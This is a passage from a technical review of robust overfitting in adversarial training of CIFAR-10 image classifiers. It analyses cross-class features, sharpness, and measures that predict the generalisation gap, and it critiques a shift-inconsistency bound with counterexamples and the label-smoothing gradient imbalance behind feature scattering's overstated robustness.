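On CIFAR-10, certainty on attacked training images was higher at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). The final network's predictions on attacked training images also differed more from its predictions on attacked test images than the checkpoint's did. This difference partly restates the gap between robust training and test accuracy, because a network with high robust training accuracy must classify most attacked training images correctly. Certainty alone also cannot determine robustness, because doubling scores of 4, 1 and 1 to 8, 2 and 2 raises their variance from 2 to 8 without changing any decision.

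Zhang, Backes and Zhang also prove a theorem about a linear classifier with one robust feature and many weak ones. Within some range, a stronger training attack produces less certain examples, and one training step on them gives more robustness. But attack strength causes both changes, so the theorem doesn't isolate the effect of certainty.

### Losing features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines which features the network relies on less as it fits the training set more closely. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". They help rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise an automobile's truck score. With one-hot labels, the loss penalises any probability the network gives to "truck" for an automobile, so late in training the network can lower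 its loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features unique to automobiles.

To measure this, they multiply each latent feature of an attacked test image by the weight that connects it to the image's own class. Each product is that feature's contribution to the class's score. They average the lists of products within each class, compute the cosine similarity between the averages for every two classes, and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the total can't exceed 90.

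| Training budget | Similarity, best checkpoint | Similarity, last | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

With a budget of 8/255, similarity rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell. With a budget of 2/255, there was no significant difference between the best and last checkpoints. There was also little difference with knowledge distillation, in which the network learns from another network's softer predictions instead of one-hot labels. These results are correlational, because Wei and colleagues didn't restore the shared features of an overfitted network to see whether its robustness came back.

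They do offer a theoretical argument, using a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that training gives the shared features no weight once the perturbation budget exceeds $(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi)/2$. They also prove that increasing the weight on shared features, up to the weight on class-specific ones, always makes the right class more likely to outscore another class under attack.

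But the second theorem compares the right class with one wrong class at a time, whereas a correct answer requires the right class to beat both wrong ones. For example, with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.3 (above the threshold of 0.22), raising the shared weights from zero to equal the class-specific ones increases the chance of beating a given wrong class from 66% to 71%. But it reduces the chance of beating both from 66% to 57%. Dropping the shared features helps in this case, so the model doesn't show that adversarial training discards useful features. The evidence for that comes from the measurements on real networks.

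### Sharp minima and noisy updates

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the trained weights. In a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, while in a flat one it makes little difference. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, treat the weights as jittering around a point, because each update uses a random batch of images. They bound the expected robust test loss by a sum of terms, one of which is

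$$\frac12\sum_i \lambda_i\sigma_i^2, \qquad \lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)} .$$

For each direction $i$ in weight space, $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights and $\gamma_i$ is the gradient noise. The learning rate is $\eta$, and the momentum $\kappa$ is the share of the previous update that carries over to the next. The formula on the right holds once the jitter has settled.

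Training is stable only if every $\lambda_i$ stays below $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$. With the usual momentum of $\kappa = 0.9$, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and 380 at $\eta = 0.01$. Cutting the learning rate shrinks the jitter at once, which matches the sudden improvement in test error, but it also raises the limit, so the network can move into more sharply curved regions. In Xu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 run, the largest curvatures grew about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold between epochs 100 and 150. The term above also grew as test error rose.

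In ordinary training, curvature and noise also rose after the first cut, but they dropped to nearly zero after the second. Perturbing the weights during adversarial training, a known remedy, kept both low.

The measurements are informative, but their link to the gap is weaker than it first appears because curvature mostly cancels out of the formula. The weights vary less in sharper directions, so at a learning rate of 0.01, a rise in curvature from 20 to 80 would increase $\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$ by only 20%, while doubling the noise would double it.

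A more basic problem is that the term that tracks the rise in test error belongs, in the derivation, to the average training loss of the jittering weights. It isn't in the part of the bound that covers the difference between training and test loss. That part depends on how far the distribution of weights has moved from a fixed starting distribution, and Xu and Zhang found that its main changing piece jumps at each cut and then stays roughly level.

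### Which measures predict the gap

If sharpness or confidence causes the gap, it should help predict which networks have a large one. Kim, Park and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying eight settings that included the architecture, the training method, the use of extra data and early stopping. They measured the gap with ten-step PGD, then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by gap. For this they used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two rankings match and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other.

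The table gives $\tau$ over all the networks, then its average within groups of networks with similar loss on attacked training images.

| Measure, on training images | All networks | Similar attacked training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked images | −0.78 | – |
| Probability margin on attacked images | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Difference between clean and attacked predictions | −0.45 | −0.09 |
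| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Sharpness under worst-case weight changes | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Average loss under random weight changes | −0.36 | −0.12 |
| Size of the input gradient | −0.42 | −0.35 |

The probability margin is the probability a network gives the correct class minus the highest probability it gives any other class. Networks with wider margins on attacked training images tend to have a larger gap, defined as training robustness minus test robustness, mainly because both the margin and the gap reflect how closely the network fits those images. The correlation almost disappears among networks with similar training loss. It also follows partly from the definition of the gap, since wider margins go with higher training robustness. Test robustness was highest when the loss on attacked training images was between 0.5 and 1.0, so lowering the loss further didn't help.

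Smoother networks, whose predictions changed less under attack, tended to have larger gaps, though the relationship again nearly vanished among networks with similar training loss. Boundary thickness, a version of the margin measured between clean and attacked images, predicted the gap well among networks trained with standard PGD, but not when networks trained with TRADES and other methods were included.

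Most flatness measures did poorly. One measure, which reflects how much the weights can change before accuracy on attacked images suffers, reached a $\tau$ of 0.59, but mainly by separating robust networks from non-robust ones. When training loss was similar, its $\tau$ was −0.19. Among networks trained without early stopping to a loss of at most 1.5, the sharper ones had smaller gaps. Dong, Xu and colleagues had found flatness more reliable than three other measures, but in a much smaller comparison that included networks trained on random labels.

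The most reliable measure was the size of the input gradient, or how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image. Larger gradients were associated with smaller gaps, even at similar training loss and on other datasets in RobustBench. This doesn't make large gradients desirable, because a network can have a small gap without being robust. No measure worked well under every combination of settings.

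### Which explanations fit together

Memorisation, overconfidence and the loss of shared features can all be part of one process. Late in training, the network closely fits attacked images that it had not fitted before. One-hot labels push it towards complete certainty on these images, and it can become more certain by dropping features that also support other classes. Under all three explanations, softer labels should help and small perturbation budgets should do little harm, so those results can't be used to choose between them.

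In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the fall in test robustness shrank from 5.3 points at a perturbation budget of 8/255 to 3.2 points at 16/255. If label noise alone set the size of the fall, one would expect it to be bigger at the larger budget. They attribute the smaller fall to the network learning fewer shared features in the first place. It may also be that the network can't fit such strongly attacked images closely enough to memorise them.

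The removal experiment by Yu, Han and colleagues conflicts with the strong version of the hard-example account, in which the hardest images are the only source of the fall in test robustness. Hard images can still contribute to the fall.

The results of Kim and colleagues conflict with the claim that sharpness is a general cause of lost robustness. But they compared finished networks, while Xu and Zhang followed one network through training, so a narrower claim is still possible. Curvature may rise with test error within a run and still not help rank networks trained in different ways.

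Researchers also disagree about whether the fall is permanent. With some models, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model or the training time grows, a pattern called double descent. Rice and colleagues treated the late loss of robustness as a separate phenomenon because longer training hurt at every network width. Dong, Liu and Shang trained a fairly large network for far longer, at a fixed learning rate, and its robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network got worse and did not recover, while a small one never got worse.

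## Feature shifts and a bound on the gap

Zhang and colleagues study the last hidden layer, whereas the explanations so far concern labels, confidence and the shape of the loss. They argue that an attack moves the latent features of same-class images in different directions, so the features of attacked test images end up away from those of the attacked training images that the final layer learned to classify. They support this with a theorem that bounds the robust gap by the clean gap plus a measure of how much these movements vary. The theorem is false as printed, but a weaker version holds under an extra assumption.

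### How an attack moves latent features

An image's feature shift is the latent features of its attacked version minus those of the clean original:

$$d_j = f_\theta(x_j^{adv}) - f_\theta(x_j).$$

If a clean cat photograph has the features (3, 1) and its attacked version has (2, 2), the feature shift is (−1, 1). The Wide ResNet in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has 640 latent features, so each shift is a list of 640 numbers. Tian and Mao also study dispersion, but of the attacked images rather than their latent features.

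The class mean shift is the expected feature shift over every image that could belong to class $i$, inside or outside the training set:

$$\hat d_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(z^{adv}) - f_\theta(z) \,\big|\, z \in C_i\big].$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of all images in class $i$, and $z$ is a random image from that set. We can't compute this expectation exactly, but we can estimate it from a test set.

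Shift inconsistency is the average squared distance between the training images' feature shifts and the mean shift of their class:

$$\mathrm{SiC} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j\in N_i}\big\|d_j-\hat d_i\big\|_2^2 .$$

There are $K$ classes and $n$ training images, $N_i$ is the list of training images in class $i$, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the sum by a constant $k$, but it is clearer to keep $k$ separate because it is a property of the loss rather than of the shifts.

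They describe this quantity as the average difference between the shifts of the training data and those of the whole distribution. But it also counts differences among the training shifts. Let $n_i$ be the number of training images in class $i$, and $\bar d_i$ the mean of their shifts. Then, for each class,

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in N_i}\|d_j-\hat d_i\|^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in N_i}\|d_j-\bar d_i\|^2}_{\text{spread}} \;+\; \underbrace{\|\bar d_i-\hat d_i\|^2}_{\text{offset}} .$$

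This follows from writing $d_j-\hat d_i$ as $(d_j-\bar d_i)+(\bar d_i-\hat d_i)$ and expanding the square. The cross term is zero because it has the sum of all the $d_j-\bar d_i$ as a factor, and deviations from a mean sum to zero.

If a single feature has training shifts of 1 and 3 and a class mean shift of 5, the squared distances from 5 are 16 and 4, and the inconsistency is their average, 10. The training shifts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the squared offset between 2 and 5 is 9.

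Only the offset compares training images with unseen ones, and the total inconsistency doesn't show how much of it is offset. For example, if the class mean is 5, training shifts of 2 and 8 give an inconsistency of 9, all of it spread, because their mean is also 5. Training shifts of 2 and 2 give the same total, but all of it is offset.

The spread will usually be much larger than the offset unless the network responds differently to images it has trained on. If an attack shifts training images and unseen images according to the same distribution, then with 5,000 training images per class, as in CIFAR-10, chance alone makes the offset about one five-thousandth of the spread. In that case, shift inconsistency mostly reflects variety among the images, since an attack may move a sleeping cat's features differently from a running cat's. It could be large even though the attack affects the two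 sets alike.

### The theorem

Zhang and colleagues assume that the $n$ training images are independent draws from a distribution with $K$ classes. They also assume that the loss never exceeds some number $M$ and is $k$-Lipschitz. In terms of latent features, this means that moving the features by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $kr$. Their Theorem 3.1 then holds that, for any $\delta>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

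$$\mathrm{RGE} \;\le\; \mathrm{GE} \;+\; \frac{k}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j\in N_i}\big\|d_j-\hat d_i\big\|_2^2 \;+\; M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

RGE is the robust generalisation gap measured in loss, and GE is the same gap on clean images. The middle term is $k$ times the shift inconsistency, and the last term shrinks as the training set grows. Here $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails because the training set is unrepresentative, not a change to an image.

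The constant $k$ also differs from the Lipschitz constant in *Does Order Matter*, which limits how fast the loss can change with the input image. A network can have a small $k$ and still be fragile, because $k$ does not measure how much the earlier layers magnify a change in the pixels.

For CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and 50,000 training images, the last term is about $0.02M$ at $\delta=0.05$. CIFAR-100 divides the same number of images among 100 classes, which raises the term to about $0.054M$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so $M$ depends on the lowest probability the network assigns to the correct class, including under attack. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, $M$ is 9.2 and the CIFAR-10 term is 0.18.

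Zhang and colleagues reason that ordinary training already achieves a fairly small clean gap, which leaves shift inconsistency to account for the rest. In the slides for their conference talk, they equate shift inconsistency with the difference between the robust and clean gaps. Even a correct upper bound wouldn't justify that, because the inconsistency could still be large when the gaps are equal. Their other support is a set of plots in which the two quantities change together during training.

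### The theorem's root in algorithmic robustness

The sample-size term comes from a general result about learning that doesn't involve an attacker. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm robust if its loss on a new example is close to its loss on any similar training example. They divide all possible labelled inputs into $K$ cells, chosen without looking at the training set. The algorithm is $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust if the loss at each training example differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from the loss at every other point in its cell. Here $\varepsilon$ bounds a difference in loss and is not an attack budget.

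One of their examples is a two-class classifier whose boundary is at least a distance $\gamma$ from every training input. If the input space is divided into cells no more than $\gamma$ across, and each cell is split by label, then a new input that shares a cell with a training example has the same label and lies on the same side of the boundary. The classifier is therefore right on both or wrong on both, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.

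For a loss between 0 and $M$, Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\big| \;\le\; \varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The expected loss weights each cell by its true probability, while the training loss weights it by the share of training examples that fall there. Replacing the true probabilities with those shares changes the result by at most $M$ times the total absolute difference between them. The probability that this total reaches $\lambda$ is at most $2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$, by a standard inequality for random counts. Setting that expression equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the square root in the bound. The remaining error comes from comparing points in the same cell and is at most $\varepsilon$.

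Researchers have since applied this result to problems from support vector machines to facial recognition, as *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) describes. Later work has tightened the sample-size term but, according to *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024), has not changed the role of $\varepsilon$.

Zhang and colleagues keep the square root but let $K$ count classes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the usual version, in which a cell groups similar points of the same class. Small cells keep $\varepsilon$ small, but covering a space of images takes a huge number of them. Even splitting the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values in half produces $2^{3072}$ cells, a number with 925 digits. With 50,000 training images, the square root passes 1 once $K$ exceeds about 36,000. The bound is then larger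 than $M$, the largest possible gap, and gives no information.

Using ten classes as the cells makes the sample-size term tiny, but $\varepsilon$ must then bound the difference in loss between a cat in the training set and any other cat. In Theorem 3.1, the clean gap and the inconsistency term replace $\varepsilon$, so the theorem can hold only if together they are large enough to bound that difference.

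Xu and Mannor's result applies directly to robustness against attacks, because the loss after an attack is also bounded. If each class is a cell, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in attacked loss between a training image and any other image of its class. The resulting bound on the robust gap is valid, but a single badly misclassified image is enough to make it useless.

### A counterexample

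Zhang and colleagues leave the proof to a supplement, and this counterexample concerns the theorem as stated in the paper. Suppose there is one class and one latent feature. The loss is 0 if the feature is 1 or more, 1 if it is 0 or less, and linear in between, so both $k$ and $M$ are 1. After training, the feature is 2 for every training image and 1 for every unseen image. An attack lowers every image's feature by 1.

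| Images | Clean feature | Clean loss | Attacked feature | Attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unseen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The clean gap is 0. Every feature shift is −1, the same as the class mean shift, so the shift inconsistency is also 0. The theorem therefore bounds the robust gap by the sample-size term alone. The actual robust gap is 1, the largest possible.

Suppose the data consist of ten million equally likely images, each more than twice the attack budget from every other, so that a network can treat the region around each image separately. A large enough network can memorise whichever 50,000 images it trains on and give those a feature of 2. The robust gap is then at least 0.995, whereas the theorem's bound at $\delta=0.05$ is about 0.01. This holds for every training set, so the unlucky training sets that $\delta$ allows for can't explain the discrepancy.

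The same thing happens with cross-entropy, so it does not depend on the loss having a flat part, where moving a feature from 2 to 1 leaves the loss at 0. With two classes, cross-entropy equals $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct class's score minus the other's. Suppose training images have a margin of 6, unseen images have a margin of 3, and an attack reduces every margin by 4.

The clean losses are 0.002 on training images and 0.049 on unseen ones, a gap of about 0.05. Under attack, the margins are 2 and −1 and the losses are 0.13 and 1.31, so the robust gap is 1.19. Shift inconsistency is still 0, and with 50,000 training images the theorem's bound is about 0.06. The network classifies every clean image correctly, but attacks make it misclassify every unseen image and no training images.

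The theorem fails because it accounts for how far an attack moves the features but not for where they start. A shift that does little harm to an image far inside the correct region can carry an image near the boundary across it. A proof along Xu and Mannor's lines would arrive at a comparison of attacked losses within each class. To get from there to the clean gap plus the inconsistency, it would need something like

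$$|l(a+u)-l(b+v)| \;\le\; |l(a)-l(b)| + k\|u-v\| ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are clean features and $u$ and $v$ are their shifts. In the one-feature example, $a$ is 1, $b$ is 2 and both shifts are −1, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

The theorem would still fail even if training and unseen images started with the same features. Consider an example with the same one-feature loss, where every clean image has a feature of 1. The attack leaves the training features unchanged, but lowers half of the unseen features by 1 and raises the other half by 1. The class mean shift and every training shift are then 0, so the inconsistency is again 0. But half of the unseen images have a loss of 1, so the robust gap is 0.5. Shift inconsistency doesn't capture this gap because it includes the unseen shifts only through their mean.

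### Why the distance should not be squared

A separate error is the square in the inconsistency term. If the loss is $k$-Lipschitz, a shift that differs from the class mean shift by 0.1 can change the loss by up to $0.1k$, but the squared term allows for only $0.01k$. Squaring shrinks any distance below 1, and Zhang and colleagues plot their measured inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 0.3.

In Xu and Mannor's own examples, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the distance, not its square. If the loss has a Lipschitz constant $c$ and the points in a cell are at most $\gamma$ apart, then $\varepsilon$ is $c\gamma$. For a network of $D$ layers, $\varepsilon$ is $\alpha^D\gamma$ if the activation functions never magnify a difference and the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most $\alpha$. With ten layers and $\alpha=2$, that is $1{,}024\gamma$, which is large but still proportional to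 the distance. Limiting the curvature of the loss could give a squared distance, but only if the part of the change that is proportional to distance cancelled out.

The square also makes the bound depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Halving all the latent features of a trained network and doubling the weights of its final layer leaves its scores for every input unchanged. Both gaps and $M$ also stay the same. The squared distances fall to a quarter of their old values, while $k$ doubles because a given change in the features now has twice the effect. The inconsistency term therefore halves, and ten such rescalings shrink it about a thousandfold.

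If the theorem held for every network, rescaling could make the inconsistency term arbitrarily small, so the robust gap could never exceed the clean gap by more than the sample-size term. An unsquared distance avoids this problem, because halving the distance exactly offsets doubling $k$.

Real networks exceed that limit. We can compare it with published accuracies by using a loss that is 1 for every wrong answer and drops steeply to 0 just inside the correct side of the boundary, so its average is almost the error rate. This loss has a very large $k$, but enough rescaling still makes the inconsistency term negligible. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a clean gap of about 13 points. With $M=1$, the sample-size term adds 2 points, so the theorem would limit the robust gap to about 15 points, but the measured robust gap was about 53.

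### An assumption that repairs the bound

A bound that always holds has to include the starting points and the unseen shifts. Split an image's attacked loss into its clean loss, the change that the class mean shift would cause, and a correction for the difference between the image's own shift and that mean. The Lipschitz condition limits the correction to $k$ times the distance between the two shifts. Averaging over the training set and over the whole distribution, and then subtracting, gives

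$$\mathrm{RGE} \;\le\; \mathrm{GE} + k\,(A_{\text{train}} + A_{\text{new}}) + C .$$

$A_{\text{train}}$ is the average distance between a training image's shift and its class mean shift, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the same average for new images. Applying the class mean shift to every image raises the average loss on both new data and training data, and $C$ is the difference between these two increases.

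| Example | Clean gap | $A_{\text{train}}$ | $A_{\text{new}}$ | $C$ | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, every shift −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, every margin down by 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| One feature, unseen shifts of −1 and +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Theorem 3.1 includes $A_{\text{train}}$ only in squared form. It has no term for $A_{\text{new}}$, and its sample-size term covers only the part of $C$ that comes from uneven numbers of training images per class.

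The missing terms are unnecessary if, within each class, the loss has the same slope everywhere that the clean and attacked features go. A given shift then changes the loss by the same amount wherever it starts. Deviations from the mean shift also stop mattering on average, because the extra loss from one image's shift cancels the saving from another's. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

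$$\mathrm{RGE} \;\le\; \mathrm{GE} + k\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i}{n}\,\|\bar d_i-\hat d_i\| + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The middle term is now the distance between the mean training shift and the class mean shift, averaged over the training images. In each class, this distance is the square root of the offset, and the spread no longer appears. The average is never larger than the square root of the shift inconsistency, so under the same assumption, Theorem 3.1 becomes true if $k\sqrt{\mathrm{SiC}}$ replaces $k\,\mathrm{SiC}$.

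Cross-entropy satisfies the assumption only approximately, and only over short distances. In the two-class example, the size of the loss's slope equals the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, which is 0.0025 at a margin of 6 and 0.73 at a margin of −1. The assumption is least plausible for a network that has closely fitted its training images. Such a network tends to be more confident about those images than about new ones, so the training images start on a flatter part of the loss.

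With a curved loss, the spread can still affect robustness through $A_{\text{train}}$. But a smaller spread doesn't by itself bring the training shifts closer to the unseen ones. The regulariser that Zhang and colleagues built on the theorem replaces the unknown class mean shift with the average over training images, so it penalises the spread but not the offset.

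## Evidence that training and test features diverge under attack

The theorem can't establish that inconsistent shifts cause the gap, so the claim depends on measurements. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues plotted the latent features of CIFAR-10 images and tracked how inconsistent the shifts were during training. They measured only networks trained with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training that later proved much less robust than it first appeared.

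### How feature scattering makes its training examples

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) presents a training method designed to avoid label leaking. An attack computed from an image's label can leave a pattern that reveals the label, so the network learns to classify images by that pattern instead of by their content. Feature scattering computes its attacks without labels. It changes a batch of images so that their features, as a group, end up far from those of the clean batch.

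It measures the distance between the two groups by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one set of points to another:

$$D = \min_{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} T_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(f_i, f'_j)\big).$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector of clean image $i$, $f'_j$ is that of attacked image $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight of that pair in the matching. The weights for each image add up to $1/n$.

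If an attack on a batch of two images with perpendicular features gave each image the other's features, both images would change completely, but $D$ would be 0 because the matching could swap them. To increase $D$, the attack has to move features to places that no clean image in the batch occupies.

The program randomly perturbs each image within the budget of 8/255, then takes one step of that size to raise $D$. It trains the network on the perturbed images using cross-entropy with label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability from the correct class to the others. In Zhang and Wang's setting, the correct class keeps only about half of the probability and the other classes share the rest equally.

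Their network kept 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD, compared with 44.9% for plain adversarial training. Its lowest reported accuracy was 60.6%, under a 100-step CW attack, which is PGD with a margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score).

### What the feature plots show

Zhang and colleagues attacked training and test images with twenty-step PGD and twenty-step CW, then used t-SNE to plot the latent features in two dimensions. On clean images, the training and test points of each class lay close together. Under attack, some test points lay away from the training points of their class, and under CW some classes lost their earlier structure. In separate plots of the feature shifts, the test shifts were dispersed and differed from the training shifts.

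Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It first turns distances between feature vectors into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|f_i-f_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\|f_i-f_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

It then searches for positions on the page that give similar probabilities, using a formula whose value falls off more slowly with distance. The scale $\sigma_i$ varies by point so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours.

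t-SNE therefore preserves which points are neighbors much better than it preserves distances. Suppose the images of one class have features about 1 apart and those of another class about 10 apart. The two classes can look equally compact in the plot because $\sigma_i$ adapts. Its plots are therefore poor evidence about dispersion, the quantity in dispute. The distance between two clusters is also unreliable, and positions in two separately computed plots have no common scale or orientation.

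A plot of both training and test points can still show whether they mix. If an attacked test cat lies among attacked training dogs, the network has probably given it dog-like features. But this should happen in any network with a robust generalisation gap, because the final layer classifies an image from its latent features alone. If it gets 90% of attacked training images right and 70% of attacked test images, the two sets of features can't have the same distribution within each class.

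Some divergence is therefore certain even without the plots. Zhang and colleagues' explanation also requires that the attack move training and test features differently, and that this difference account for the errors. The plots don't distinguish this explanation from the one in the counterexample to their theorem, where the attack moves all features equally but test images start closer to the decision boundary.

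The loss of robustness on test images could also cause the dispersion, rather than result from it. A successful attack has to move an image's features into the region of a wrong class, whereas a failed one may barely move them. If more attacks succeed on test images than on training images, and they lead to different wrong classes, the test shifts will be more dispersed.

### Shift inconsistency during training

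The second piece of evidence is a set of curves from epoch 60 to epoch 190. One curve is shift inconsistency. The other is the excess accuracy gap, meaning the gap under attack minus the gap on clean images:

$$\big|\mathrm{Acc}_{test}^{adv}-\mathrm{Acc}_{train}^{adv}\big| - \big|\mathrm{Acc}_{test}-\mathrm{Acc}_{train}\big| .$$

For example, if a network's training and test accuracies are 90% and 70% under attack, and 99% and 90% on clean images, the excess gap is 20 minus 9, or 11 percentage points.

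Zhang and colleagues found that the two curves changed together under both PGD and CW. They concluded that some Lipschitz constant $k$ and some additive constant would make their bound tight. But the network and its loss determine $k$, so it can't be chosen to make the curves fit. Any two curves with the same shape will match after rescaling and shifting one of them.

Both curves also come from the same training runs, during which other things change, including the learning rate. It drops tenfold at epoch 60, where the plotted period starts, and again at epoch 90, within that period. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, robust test error changed abruptly after such a cut. A cut could therefore affect both the gap and the features without either one affecting the other.

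The measured inconsistency also differs from the quantity in the theorem. The printed formula compares each training image's shift with one mean over the whole test set, while the theorem uses a separate mean for each class. Suppose an attack shifts training and test data identically, lowering a single feature by 1 for every cat and raising it by 1 for every truck. The inconsistency in the theorem is 0, but with equal numbers of cats and trucks, the mean shift over the whole test set is also 0, so the measured inconsistency is 1.

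Even with the right class means, the measure can reveal little about the gap, as a simple example shows. Suppose a failed attack leaves an image's features unchanged, and a successful one moves them a distance of 1 in one of nine perpendicular directions, one for each wrong class.

| Attack success on training images | Attack success on unseen images | Accuracy gap | Shift inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
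| 30% | 30% | 0 points | 0.290 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 0.103 |

The inconsistency mainly reflects how often the attack succeeds on training images, so it falls by almost two thirds even as the gap opens. The offset between the shifts on training and unseen data contributes only 0.004 of the final inconsistency of 0.103.

Zhang and colleagues saw the inconsistency and the gap move together, so this model leaves something out, possibly the scale of the features, which can change without affecting accuracy. If all features doubled in size during training, the inconsistency would end at 0.41 instead of 0.103 and so rise along with the gap. Dividing by the typical distance between clean features would remove this ambiguity.

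### Stronger attacks reverse the ranking

Feature scattering is an awkward test case for a theory about feature shifts because it trains directly on images chosen to move the features. AutoAttack also showed that it is much less robust than the PGD results suggested. Croce and Hein's individual results show which attacks missed the weakness.

| Attack | Feature scattering | Plain adversarial training |
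|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.42% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 53.10% |
| APGD-DLR, untargeted | 48.96% | 46.03% |
| FAB, targeted | 38.48% | 44.75% |
| APGD-DLR, targeted | 37.29% | 44.28% |
| AutoAttack | 36.64% | 44.04% |

Feature scattering leads by almost 20 points under the cross-entropy attack but trails by 7 under the targeted DLR attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, doesn't expose this weakness either.

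Zhang and Wang had checked for false robustness by building PGD attacks on other networks and transferring them to their own. Accuracy was 89.0% against attacks from an undefended network and 81.6% against attacks from a second network trained with feature scattering. Both were weaker than the direct attack, so the test showed no sign of false robustness. Increasing the direct attack from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy only from 70.5% to 68.6%, as would be expected if the attack had nearly found the worst case.

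In another experiment, they replaced feature scattering with a label-based attack and kept all other settings the same. This network reached 56.0% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, 11 points above plain adversarial training, although its training attack had one step instead of seven. The result looks suspicious in hindsight. Something other than feature scattering must have raised the PGD score, and label smoothing is a likely contributor.

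### Imbalanced gradients and label smoothing

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe how an attack can have usable gradients and still go the wrong way. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_x(z_{max}-z_y) = \nabla_x z_{max} + \nabla_x(-z_y) .$$

The first part raises the score of the strongest wrong class, and the second lowers the score of the correct class. If they have opposite signs at a pixel, the one with the larger magnitude determines the sign of the sum. PGD uses only that sign, so the smaller part has no effect on its step at that pixel.

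Their illustration has one input value, which starts at 0 and can change by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct class's score steeply, while moving left raises the wrong class's score gently. The attack therefore moves right until it reaches the limit at +2, where the classifier is still correct and further steps wouldn't help. At −2, the classifier would have chosen the wrong class.

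Ma and colleagues measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio. They take the input values where the two parts conflict, add up the net gradient sizes separately for the values each part dominates, and divide the larger total by the smaller. Feature scattering had a much higher ratio than plain adversarial training. A high ratio may indicate a problem but doesn't measure robustness, because the imbalance can fade as an attack proceeds.

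They also designed an attack to get around it. For the first 20 steps, the attack only raises the wrong class's score or only lowers the correct class's score, alternating between restarts. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin loss. Accuracy fell from 69.35% under PGD to 42.16% under this attack for feature scattering, but only from 45.32% to 44.70% for plain adversarial training. A version that targets each wrong class in turn lowered feature scattering's accuracy to 36.72%, almost the same as under AutoAttack.

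Label smoothing can cause this imbalance because it trains the network to give all the wrong classes equal probability. Their scores then respond weakly to changes in the image, so the correct class's score dominates the gradient. Ma and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of network, each with and without smoothing.

| Training | PGD | Ma and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.00% | 0.00% |
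| Clean images, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial training, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

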